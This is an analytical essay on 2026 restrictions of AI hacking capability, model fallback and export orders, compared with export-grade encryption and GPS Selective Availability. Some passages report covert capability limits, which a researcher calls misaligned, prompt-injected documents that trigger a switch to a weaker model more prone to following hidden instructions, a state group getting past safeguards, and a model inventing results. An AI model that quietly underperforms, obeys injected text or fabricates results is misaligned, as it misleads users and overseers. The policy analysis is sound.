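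Hiding the limits has some justification, because a determined user can learn from a visible refusal exactly which requests to rephrase. But users who don't know that an answer is worse can't look for a better one elsewhere. According to Understanding AI, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that secretly becomes less capable "categorically misaligned". Others worried that academics could no longer trust their own tests of the model. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the work it was hindering others from doing (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

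Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 instead. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Anthropic now discourages probing in another way, by charging for some flagged requests, including those on biology and AI development, even when Fable 5 wrote nothing, so people with harmless questions sometimes pay too.

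The reversal was quick because Anthropic itself had described the practice, on page 13 of a 319-page document. It had disclosed the policy but not the individual cases. Bluetooth's specification similarly allowed short keys openly, but users could not see when a device had one. If Anthropic had left out the description, outsiders would have struggled to find a limit that affected three requests in ten thousand.

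### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI was passing some requests to a weaker model months before Fable 5 existed. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was highly capable at hacking, but treated it as such because it could not rule this out. When automated monitors flagged a request as suspicious, OpenAI passed it to the older GPT-5.2.

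Some users apparently were not notified at first when they were rerouted. In *Ask HN* (2026), a forum post, a subscriber reported that the model had suddenly become slower and felt different, and that detailed logging showed GPT-5.2 was answering. A post in another forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes an announcement that OpenAI planned to notify users of the rerouting. Two forum posts are thin evidence, but they agree, and the plan suggests that at least some notifications were missing.

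*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a developer's guide, says the notices were in place by April. It also says that after repeated flags, OpenAI could take the stricter step of rerouting all requests from an account until the user obtained Trusted Access or the restriction expired. Developers had reported dozens of false alarms, often while working on ordinary login code, and in one case while only tidying up a user interface. These reports don't show how common such mistakes were, because the number of requests the monitors checked is unknown.

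For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a gentler procedure. It pauses a suspicious request to run an additional automated check, then shows or withholds the answer. The user may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, but OpenAI says this control will not switch models silently. If an account sends many risky-looking requests in a short time, the extra checks may run on everything it sends to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, including requests unrelated to hacking or biology.

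Companies that build products on OpenAI's models face a larger risk, because one customer's behaviour can interrupt the service for all the others. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that an entire organisation can temporarily lose access to models with strong hacking abilities after suspicious activity. If the organisation labels each user with a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the person responsible, after a human review and warnings.

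Checks on requests can become checks on the people who make them. A user's past requests affect how OpenAI treats the next one, and Anthropic considers "account trust signals" when it filters requests to Opus 5. Someone whose legitimate work looks suspicious, such as a security researcher who hasn't applied for vetted access, may get a weaker tier for unrelated work too.

### Is fallback a downgrade attack?

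In FREAK and Logjam, an attacker made a browser and a server use a weaker key than both would have chosen. Fallback can similarly give a user Opus 4.8 when they selected Fable 5. Because Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, a file or web page written by somebody else can trigger the switch. The weaker model then continues the same conversation, presumably with access to the same documents.

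But the switch alone gives an attacker very little. Anyone who broke a 512-bit key could read the whole connection, whereas a conversation with Opus 4.8 is as private as one with Fable 5. An attacker would benefit only if Opus 4.8 then did something harmful that Fable 5 would have avoided. This seems most likely with coding agents, because Opus 4.8 on its own followed instructions hidden in code far more often than Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5.

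There is little published evidence on whether anyone could exploit this. Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions of their systems mention no case in which someone caused a fallback in order to harm a user. Anthropic's figures on hidden instructions cover each model separately, so they don't show what happens when an agent changes models partway through a task. An agent that has just switched might behave exactly like one that used Opus 4.8 from the start, or it might be more or less careful because of what the stronger model had already written.

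A malicious user's flagged request can end up with a model that is easier to misuse. Anthropic's automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete hacking tasks far more often than it did with Fable 5. But the user gains nothing from the fallback, because they could have chosen Opus 4.8 from the menu. If Opus 4.8 is too easy to misuse, Anthropic has to fix the model itself.

Fallback also lacks the flaw that made downgrade attacks possible in TLS, where an outsider could alter the negotiation itself. The provider of a hosted model chooses which model to run on its own computers, and an outsider can influence that choice only through what the model reads. Customers who would rather have no answer than a weaker one can turn fallback off. They lose only some answers by doing so, whereas an online shop that turned off 40-bit encryption in the 1990s lost foreign customers. But fallback is on by default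 in Anthropic's own apps, and experience with Windows NT suggests that many people never change a default.

The notice helps only if somebody reads it. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 sometimes handed over to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the change in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so the testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. A company that leaves agents running overnight may not check the logs, and the weaker model would then be working on its code without anyone knowing. This is the case in which fallback is most like a downgrade. The company could, however, program its software to watch for the log entry and stop whenever the model changes.

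## Defenders with weaker tools and the move to other suppliers

A restriction on AI models can put people at risk even if they never use those models. Programmers use AI to search software for flaws, and a flaw that a browser's developers miss is in every copy of the browser, in the United States as well as abroad. If an export rule gives some of those developers a worse tool, everyone who uses the browser may be exposed to flaws that a better tool would have found.

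The developers often live in several countries. Frederik Braun, who manages the application security team for the Firefox browser, works from Berlin. Under the June 2026 order, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let him use Mythos 5 there. The partial exemption two weeks later covered foreign employees of listed American organisations, but not volunteers abroad who maintain components that American companies build into their products.

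When a vetted American company fixes a flaw in a shared program, restricted users abroad, who have the same flaw, get the fix too. A restriction therefore does the most harm to software that only restricted users examine, such as a foreign hospital's own patient system. The amount of harm depends on how much better a strong model is than a weak one at finding flaws.

### What Mythos Preview found

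Mozilla, which develops Firefox, was among the organisations that got Mythos Preview before the public had any comparable model. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 security flaws that Mozilla had found with the model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of these high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Another 80 were moderate and 11 were low. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

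A flaw with a high rating wouldn't necessarily have let an attacker take over someone's computer. Firefox has several layers of protection, so attackers generally have to combine flaws, and Mozilla usually doesn't build attacks to find out which flaws would work. Mozilla said that an elite researcher could have found any of the flaws, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. But no team of people had found so many so quickly, and two of the flaws that Mozilla described in detail were 15 and 20 years old.

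Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had helped uncover 22 security flaws in Firefox 148, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*. The twelvefold increase with the stronger model can't be attributed to the model alone, because Mozilla had also changed its methods. After fixing an initial set of flaws that Anthropic reported in February, it built a system that ran many copies of a model at once, gave each a file to search, and made it write and run a test for every flaw it suspected. Mozilla started this system with Opus 4.6 and later switched to Mythos Preview. It credits both the better models and its improved methods for the results.

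Roughly 37 of Mozilla's 423 fixes in April came from the same system running other models, which anyone could buy. That was more than Mozilla had fixed by all methods in a typical month the year before. Mozilla advises other projects to start with whatever modern model they have, because most of the work is building the system and a better model is easy to add later. A team restricted to weaker models could follow this advice.

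Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of internet applications, ran Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports, without giving counts, that other leading models found "a fair number" of the same flaws and sometimes reasoned about them better than Cloudflare expected. But they tended to stop after describing a flaw, without establishing whether anyone could exploit it. Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, and could write and run a program to prove that a flaw was real.

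Proof that a flaw is real helps defenders because they spend so much time checking reports. When Cloudflare asks a model to find flaws, the model will report some whether or not the code has any, and people then have to examine each one. A working demonstration lets them go straight to the repair. Mythos Preview also combined minor flaws that would otherwise have sat in a backlog.

### What weaker models found

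Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* makes the strongest case that defenders can manage without Mythos. Fort took flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise the model and gave the relevant code to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight detected a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text). Results varied widely on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. One model worked it out in full, while another classified the code as secure.

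Fort's company, AISLE, runs a competing system for finding flaws, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model. The test was also much easier than the original task, because Fort had already picked out the faulty function, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it in an entire operating system. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. Only one correctly identified it as safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time.

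Fort argues that this makes the surrounding system more important, because it can catch false alarms before they reach a person. That seems right, but it also means a defender with a weak model needs more expertise and staff. A large company can supply these, but a volunteer who maintains a small library probably can't.

GLM-5.3, the Chinese model whose weights Z.ai initially held back, is a stronger example than any of Fort's small models. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Z.ai's scores for the model suggest it is about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them.

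| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw from a description | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym | Build attacks within six hours | 130 completed | 247 completed |

Opus 4.8 also came close to Mythos 5 on CyberGym but fell far behind at building attacks on Firefox. If defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws, while attackers need working attacks, then a weaker tier takes more from attackers than from defenders, which is an argument for having one. The main evidence against this is Cloudflare's experience, where the model's reports were worth reading because it could build attacks. Which consideration matters more probably depends on the defender. A team with a hundred engineers can check doubtful reports itself, as Mozilla did, but a small team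 would benefit from having a working attack as proof.

Older models that are weaker than today's best have also been useful. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that in July 2025 found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it.

### The security experts' letter

Two days after the June order, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, and other security experts published an open letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, asking the government to lift the order. The letter had over 40 signatures by that Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). SC Media later counted 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. Some signatories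 ran companies that sell security products, so they knew the subject well but also had business interests to consider.

The signatories argued that the reported bypass only let people review code for flaws, which they considered defensive work. Like Anthropic, they said other public models could do the same. They concluded that removing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would not stop attackers but would slow the people repairing software, while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They asked that any restrictions be based on scientific evidence and be no broader than necessary.

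Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, objected that the letter contradicted itself. The signatories called these models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, yet complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Both claims can be true if the models were only somewhat better than the alternatives, but then the order harmed defenders only somewhat. Any argument that a restriction is pointless because substitutes exist also implies that it does limited harm to defenders, since they can use the same substitutes.

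The loss also differed between the two models. Fable 5's filters passed most security requests to Opus 4.8 anyway, and according to the letter, security experts joked about the filters on launch day. Stamos told Axios that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and ask for all its security flaws. A foreign security team that fell back on Opus 4.8 in June therefore probably lost little for security work, though it may have missed Fable 5 for ordinary programming.

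Members of Project Glasswing lost more, because they had Mythos 5 without the strict filters. But SC Media put the membership at about 200, and Korman pointed out that most defenders would lack Mythos whatever the government did. Anthropic had already put nearly every defender, American or foreign, on a weaker tier when it chose whom to admit.

### Peter Swire and the allied banks

Peter Swire, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that banks and other critical infrastructure should use the best AI to scan their own systems. He argued that if American rules keep the best tools from allied countries, attackers can break into a partner abroad and move from there into American systems. "If major European banks go down, that hurts the United States," he said.

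This argument applies to any long-lasting difference between what American and allied defenders may use, whether or not Fable 5 was unique in June 2026. The partial exemption of 26 June created such a difference, because listed American organisations got Mythos 5 back that day and European banks did not.

Swire describes a plausible way for the harm to occur, but nobody has shown that a bank was broken into because it had a weaker model. Woodward and Rogoyski, who share his concern, acknowledge that the danger lies mostly in the future, because basic security failures still account for most successful intrusions. A bank that installs updates promptly and uses an ordinary model may well be safer than a careless bank with Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an IBM study in which organisations that used security AI extensively saved more than $2 million per breach on average. Those organisations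 probably spent more on security generally, so the AI may not account for all of the savings.

Woodward and Rogoyski worry more about organisations that already struggle with old systems and small budgets. AI makes their attackers more capable, but these organisations lack the money and staff to use it themselves. A country cut off from the best models is in a similar position, even if its organisations can afford them. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to the best AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the United States has shown it can withdraw this access within days.

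### The case for restricting access

Attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw before they can exploit or repair it. Cloudflare wrote that the abilities that helped it find its own flaws would speed up attacks on every application on the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an AI-assisted attack that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had got around Anthropic's safeguards and was using the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, perhaps partly because the model invented some of its results and people had to check them.

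Strong models are also dangerous to anyone slow to install updates. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, but working out how to exploit it used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working attacks from eight. For 21 flaws in the core of Windows, it produced eight complete attacks. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that the first demonstration came within 31 minutes and the slowest complete attack took about 5.7 hours. Anthropic found that its public models could also build such attacks with their safeguards off, but fewer of them.

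Most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet fixed. Organisations often have good reasons for the delay, such as testing that an update won't crash an important system. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers could have used it against all of these organisations while Mozilla was still fixing its 271 flaws.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a delay could give defenders who have a hosted model "preparation time" before someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, another open letter, likewise describes "a limited window" to strengthen defences.

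Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks it is already too late to restrict these abilities. That same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren is right that governments can't keep these abilities from attackers permanently, but a delay of months is long enough to repair a good deal of software, as April's Firefox fixes show. Whether a restriction helps depends on who gets the model in the meantime, and a person's nationality is a poor guide to whether they maintain something important.

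### A worked example

In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI estimated on 16 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months for older open models.

Suppose that a new hosted model can find a certain kind of flaw, and that an open-weight model can do the same 6.5 months later. Vetted defenders get the hosted model immediately. Restricted defenders have to wait for the open-weight one, which attackers get on the same day. Then a flaw is exposed for

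time exposed = month the defender starts + months needed to find and fix the flaw − 6.5

or not at all if the result is negative.

| Defender | Starts in month | Fixes the flaw in month | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted, needs 2 months | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Restricted, needs 2 months | 6.5 | 8.5 | 2 |
| Restricted for only 18 days, needs 2 months | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Vetted, needs 12 months | 0 | 12 | 5.5 |
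| Restricted, needs 12 months | 6.5 | 18.5 | 12 |

These numbers are invented, except for the lag from Epoch AI and the length of the June order. In this example, the restricted defender loses a head start of 6.5 months, which is the most it can lose on any one flaw. A fast defender would otherwise finish well before the attackers start, so the restriction adds only two months of exposure. A slow defender would not finish early, so the whole delay adds to its exposure. A restriction as short as the June order causes no exposure here, because even the restricted defender finishes months before the attackers start.

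The result changes if attackers don't have to wait for open weights. A government might have a private model, or someone might gain access to a hosted model, as the unauthorised users of Mythos Preview did. If attackers have the ability in month 3, the fast vetted defender still finishes a month ahead, but the fast restricted defender is exposed for 5.5 months.

In most cases the harm ends when the restricted defender repairs the flaw, but it could last in two ways. First, the flaw may never be repaired. For example, a company might support a cheap router until month 4 and then stop. Its engineers might have found the flaw in time for the last update if they had been able to use the strong model. If they miss it, the flaw stays for as long as people use the router, which may be many years after the rule has ended. Second, an attacker may get in while the flaw is open. Repairing it afterwards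 doesn't remove an intruder who has found another way to stay, or undo the theft of data already copied.

The example also leaves out what happens when a vetted defender repairs shared software. Mozilla publishes its repairs in Firefox's public source code before users receive the update. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Users who hadn't yet been able to update were exposed. For shared software, then, the danger to slow users may begin when the vetted defender publishes the repair in month 2, rather than in month 6.5. Americans and foreigners both face this danger, and giving a few defenders a head start makes it worse unless the repairs reach everyone quickly.

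Some companies have responded by promising to install patches within two hours. Cloudflare doubts that this will work, because thorough testing can take a day and skipping it causes new faults. When it let a model write its own patches, a few of them quietly broke something else. Cloudflare instead recommends designing software so that one flaw doesn't give an attacker access to everything. It sells products for this purpose, but Mozilla has independent evidence supporting the idea. Mozilla's logs showed AI models repeatedly trying a kind of attack that an earlier redesign of Firefox had made impossible. Defenders restricted to weaker models can still make design changes like that.

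### Foreign encryption products in the 1990s

Restricted customers can also buy from another supplier. American software companies warned throughout the 1990s that foreign customers would do this. To support the claim, the Software Publishers Association, which had negotiated the 40-bit limit, commissioned the security company Trusted Information Systems to count foreign encryption products. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University and one from Network Associates, which sold encryption software, published a later version of the count. They found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used strong ciphers.

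These counts showed that foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere, which was the conclusion wanted by the companies that paid for them. They didn't show how many foreigners had done so, because a program with ten users counted the same as one with ten million. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the export controls failed because the knowledge spread and people could copy software almost for free. But this didn't mean that most people used strong encryption, and the National Research Council had judged that the controls slowed its use.

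Estimates of lost sales varied enormously. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a lobbying group formed by the chief executives of American computer companies, warned that the industry could lose as much as $60 billion in revenue by 2000. The National Research Council, whose study Congress had requested, thought the cost was very hard to estimate and offered only a plausible minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a worst case and the other a cautious minimum, and neither is a count of customers who actually left.

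### Who switched after June 2026

The evidence for AI is no better so far. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many foreign customers left American models because of the June order. There are plenty of statements, including two predictions about what customers will do. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward told Scientific American he feared that Chinese companies would "capture the market".

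Woodward and Rogoyski give a theoretical reason to expect customers to leave. When a country uses its control of something that others depend on, those others look for ways to stop depending on it, and repeated pressure speeds this up. They think the scramble for alternative suppliers after the June order fits this theory well. But a government can announce a search for alternatives and still keep paying its American supplier for years.

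Even good figures on usage would be hard to interpret, because customers have other reasons to choose open-weight models. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, cost $6.12. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, so an organisation running an open-weight model on its own computers might pay more or less. Customers who keep sensitive code on their own computers may prefer a downloadable model at any price. To isolate the effect of the June order, someone would have to show that foreign use of open-weight models rose faster than American use, or faster than it was already rising.

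The substitutes were also weaker than what American companies still offered. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but less capable than Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale to foreigners while the order was in force. A foreign defender who wanted the most capable model was therefore better off accepting Anthropic's weaker tier than switching. The main reasons to switch were to avoid the filters and to have a model that nobody could withdraw.

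### Kimi K3 and its safeguards

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, made switching suppliers more attractive. A week later, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of how well it could attack computers (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used ExploitBench and The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

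| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Chrome flaws used to run any code the attacker wants, out of 41 | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network, out of 10 | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two public models |

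Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had to switch off the American models' safeguards to test them fully, so those models' scores measure what they could do without safeguards rather than what a customer can buy. GLM-5.2 seems to be as permissive as Kimi K3. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it tasks in offensive hacking and biology, and it refused none, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

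This is an advantage for a defender whose legitimate work keeps triggering filters. But criminals now have access to the same permissive model, which can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself if somebody gives it initial access. Real networks would often be harder, because the test network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a way through. The institutes called the assessment preliminary because Kimi K3's overall score came from ExploitBench alone.

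Moonshot later released the model's weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed. After that, nobody could withdraw the model. The assessment was soon out of date, because Kimi K3.1 Pro did far better than Kimi K3 in Moonshot's own hacking test.

If a restriction pushes foreign customers towards models like these, it could weaken security even though the customers lose little ability. The provider of a hosted model can watch for misuse, and Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign because the attackers were using its computers. Had they downloaded an open-weight model, no provider would have seen their requests. But attackers can do this whether or not ordinary customers move. The restriction adds to the problem only if foreign demand encourages developers to publish stronger weights sooner, and nobody has measured that either.

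A country that moves to Chinese models becomes dependent on China instead. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could restrict its companies' future models, for example after someone used one to attack Chinese targets. Few countries can train their own leading models, because the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for them and the cost of training the best ones grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore suggest combining partial remedies, including negotiated guarantees of access, computers on which a country can run models itself, and open-weight models as a reserve. If China stopped releasing new models, copies already downloaded would keep working, but they would fall further behind new models from elsewhere at finding flaws.

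## Whether a weaker AI tier can be withdrawn cleanly

Export-grade encryption lasted because it was in millions of browsers and servers that no single company could change. The provider of a hosted AI model, by contrast, can alter or remove it in a day. A weaker tier of hosted models could therefore end as soon as the rule requiring it does. The most important part of the comparison with encryption, that the weakness outlasts the rule, would then not hold.

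Chicago Policy Review describes this control as a source of American power rather than a safety feature. Even after foreign customers adopt a hosted American model, the provider decides who is eligible, how to configure the model and what customers may do with it, and Washington increasingly influences those decisions. The article doesn't discuss how a weaker tier would end, but a company that can downgrade a customer's model without the customer's help can upgrade it the same way. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off two models within hours, and when it restored Fable 5 after the order ended, customers didn't have to install anything.

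Chicago Policy Review adds that American control is weakest once technology, expertise or a model's capabilities have spread beyond the company. AI is too new to show how much of a weaker tier's effect would remain after the tier ended. But the United States once centrally ran a weaker tier of GPS, which it ended in 2000.

### Selective Availability

Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites broadcast the time and their orbits, which receivers use to work out where they are. On 25 March 1990, the US military began deliberately making the civilian signal less accurate, a policy known as Selective Availability. *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, a government briefing from 2000, explains that the satellites sent slightly wrong times and orbital data. The errors followed a code, so military receivers could remove them. Everyone else usually got a position within about 100 metres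 of the right one.

The Defense Department added error to the GPS signal to stop potential enemies from getting 30-metre accuracy with an ordinary receiver. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) questioned whether the policy achieved much. A station at a precisely known location can measure the error and broadcast a correction, and networks of such stations already gave users an accuracy of nearly one metre. An enemy could set up its own station in less than an hour. The US government was also paying to remove the error, because several civilian agencies were planning correction networks.

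The errors also affected American soldiers. The military was short of its own receivers in the Gulf War, and many troops carried commercial ones they had bought or their families had sent. The Pentagon turned Selective Availability off so these would work properly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War*. The Pentagon turned it back on in July 1991.

President Clinton ended GPS's Selective Availability policy on 1 May 2000. According to *Selective Availability*, a page on the US government's GPS website, all the satellites changed together a few minutes after midnight, and existing receivers needed no modification. More than four million receivers were thought to be in use, and their typical error fell to between 10 and 20 metres.

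### What remained after May 2000

Switching off the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals was a far better way to end a weaker tier than the slow removal of export-grade ciphers. The errors were in the signal, so old receivers had no weak mode that an attacker could force on anyone. But some aircraft receivers had been designed for a signal with those errors.

FAA's *Exemption No. 12555* calls these "SA-On" receivers. From January 2020, aircraft in much of US airspace had to broadcast their position accurately and reliably enough for air traffic control. SA-On receivers met this standard about 95 percent of the time, compared with at least 99.9 percent for receivers that didn't assume Selective Availability was on. The exemption let airlines keep using SA-On receivers until the end of 2024. According to FAA's *Statement of Policy on Performance Requirements for Operators of Aircraft*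 (2019), the airlines first had to check whether satellite coverage would be good enough on each planned route. So some airlines still had extra work because of Selective Availability twenty years after it ended. The old assumption seems to have caused inconvenience rather than a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

The satellites also kept the ability to add errors. Six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials confirmed in a notice that they had not turned Selective Availability back on. In 2007, James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary who chaired the government's GPS advisory board, said he could not "conceive any scenario" in which using Selective Availability would be credible, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon urged not to use ability to degrade GPS signals* (2007). That September, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) announced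 that the government would stop buying satellites with this ability. The advisory board believed that keeping the unused feature had caused mistrust abroad while alternatives to GPS were emerging, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999), published 15 months before Clinton's decision, proposed one alternative to GPS, a separate European satellite system that would cost €2.2 to €2.9 billion. The Commission did not want safety-critical navigation in Europe to depend on a system outside European control. In talks the year before, the United States had offered to consider ending Selective Availability if Europe adopted GPS as its standard, but had refused to share control of the satellites. Ending Selective Availability therefore did not address Europe's main objection, and the Commission continued with the project, as CORDIS's *GALILEO project set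 to continue* reported. The Commission also wanted jobs and a share of a growing market, so it might have built Galileo even if the civilian signal had always been accurate.

American and European officials agreed that two independent systems, GPS and Galileo, would be more robust than one, so a rival system is not in itself a lasting harm. But foreign users know that a government that can lift a restriction overnight can reimpose it just as quickly, and the Commerce Department kept that option when it lifted the June 2026 order. If foreign customers respond by moving to open-weight models with fewer safeguards, the result could be worse for security than Galileo was.

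### How long hosted models stay in service

The US government controlled every GPS satellite. AI companies sell their models through several channels, each with its own retirement dates.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to its *Model deprecations*. Requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for previews. It can act faster if safety or compliance requires it. The table shows how long some models have lasted on their developers' own interfaces for business customers, counting from the date in each version's name.

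| Model version | Retirement date | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3, March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 months |
| Claude Opus 3, February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 29 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 months |

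Even the longest of these periods is short compared with the fifteen years that servers kept accepting export-grade ciphers. Cost is probably the main reason. Accepting an unused cipher costs a server's operator nothing, whereas a provider needs expensive computers to keep an old model available. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. A weaker tier might last longer if the model were cheap to run and many foreign customers were paying for it.

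These dates show how long customers could use each model but not how many were still using it. The companies also don't promise to remove a model by a particular date. Anthropic gives only the earliest possible retirement dates for its current models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was still fully supported at the end of November 2026, six weeks after its date. Anthropic declared Mythos Preview obsolete in June 2026 but has not said when it will retire the model.

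Some models also remain available after their developers officially retire them. Anthropic kept Opus 3 available to paying users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. OpenAI may sell customers dedicated computing capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown date. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, so it could bring any of them back.

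Cloud companies set their own retirement dates for models, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, tells customers that its dates may differ from the developer's. Microsoft lists GPT-4.1's retirement date as 14 October 2026 on its commercial cloud and 14 October 2027 on its US government cloud, while OpenAI plans to shut the model down on 14 January 2027. Government users can therefore stay on it the longest, although they arguably have the most to lose from an outdated model.

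### What a provider cannot take back

The argument from central control fails for open-weight models, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. If a government required a weaker open-weight model for foreigners, ending the rule would not remove any existing copies.

A provider can retire a hosted model but can't take back what the model has already produced. If a foreign hospital was limited to a weaker model, and that model wrote a login page with a security flaw, the page stays in use until the hospital replaces it. Once the restriction ends, the hospital can ask a stronger model to review the old code, which may be much easier than replacing hardware such as a radio. But someone has to think to do this, and the hospital may have no record of which model wrote the page. Weaker models don't consistently write less secure code,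 so it is unclear how much of this harm a restriction would add.

Products built around one version of a model are a smaller problem. Developers have usually adjusted them to that version's behaviour, and OpenAI advises customers to compare the old and new models' outputs, speed and cost before switching. If developers do nothing, the product generally stops working on the shutdown date, which is disruptive but hard to overlook, unlike an unused 40-bit cipher.

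Customers can also stay on a specific version until it retires instead of accepting automatic updates, according to Varshney (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum. When the version retires, Microsoft automatically moves customers with standard arrangements to a newer one, but at least in its government cloud, it does not do this for customers who have reserved computing capacity. A foreign company that had fixed its software to the weaker model might therefore keep using it for another year or more after a government lifted the restriction, without anyone deciding that it should.

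Most of what a withdrawn weaker tier leaves behind would disappear within a few years, except for downloaded weights and finished code. As long as it stays hosted, a weaker tier is much more like Selective Availability than export-grade encryption.

### End dates and a duty to remove

The 40-bit limit had no expiry date, while Selective Availability eventually had two. Congress banned Selective Availability after 1 May 1996, but the ban would cease to apply if the defence secretary submitted a plan for improving GPS, including ways to deny it to hostile forces (UNOLS's *Defense Authorization Conference Report*). The deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals continued for another four years.

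The second date worked better. Clinton (2000) recalled in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that in 1996 he had committed the government to ending the errors by 2006, with annual reviews from 2000. He ended them after the first review. By then the military could block GPS in a single region, so it no longer needed to degrade the signal worldwide. A required review probably helps most when officials have an alternative like this.

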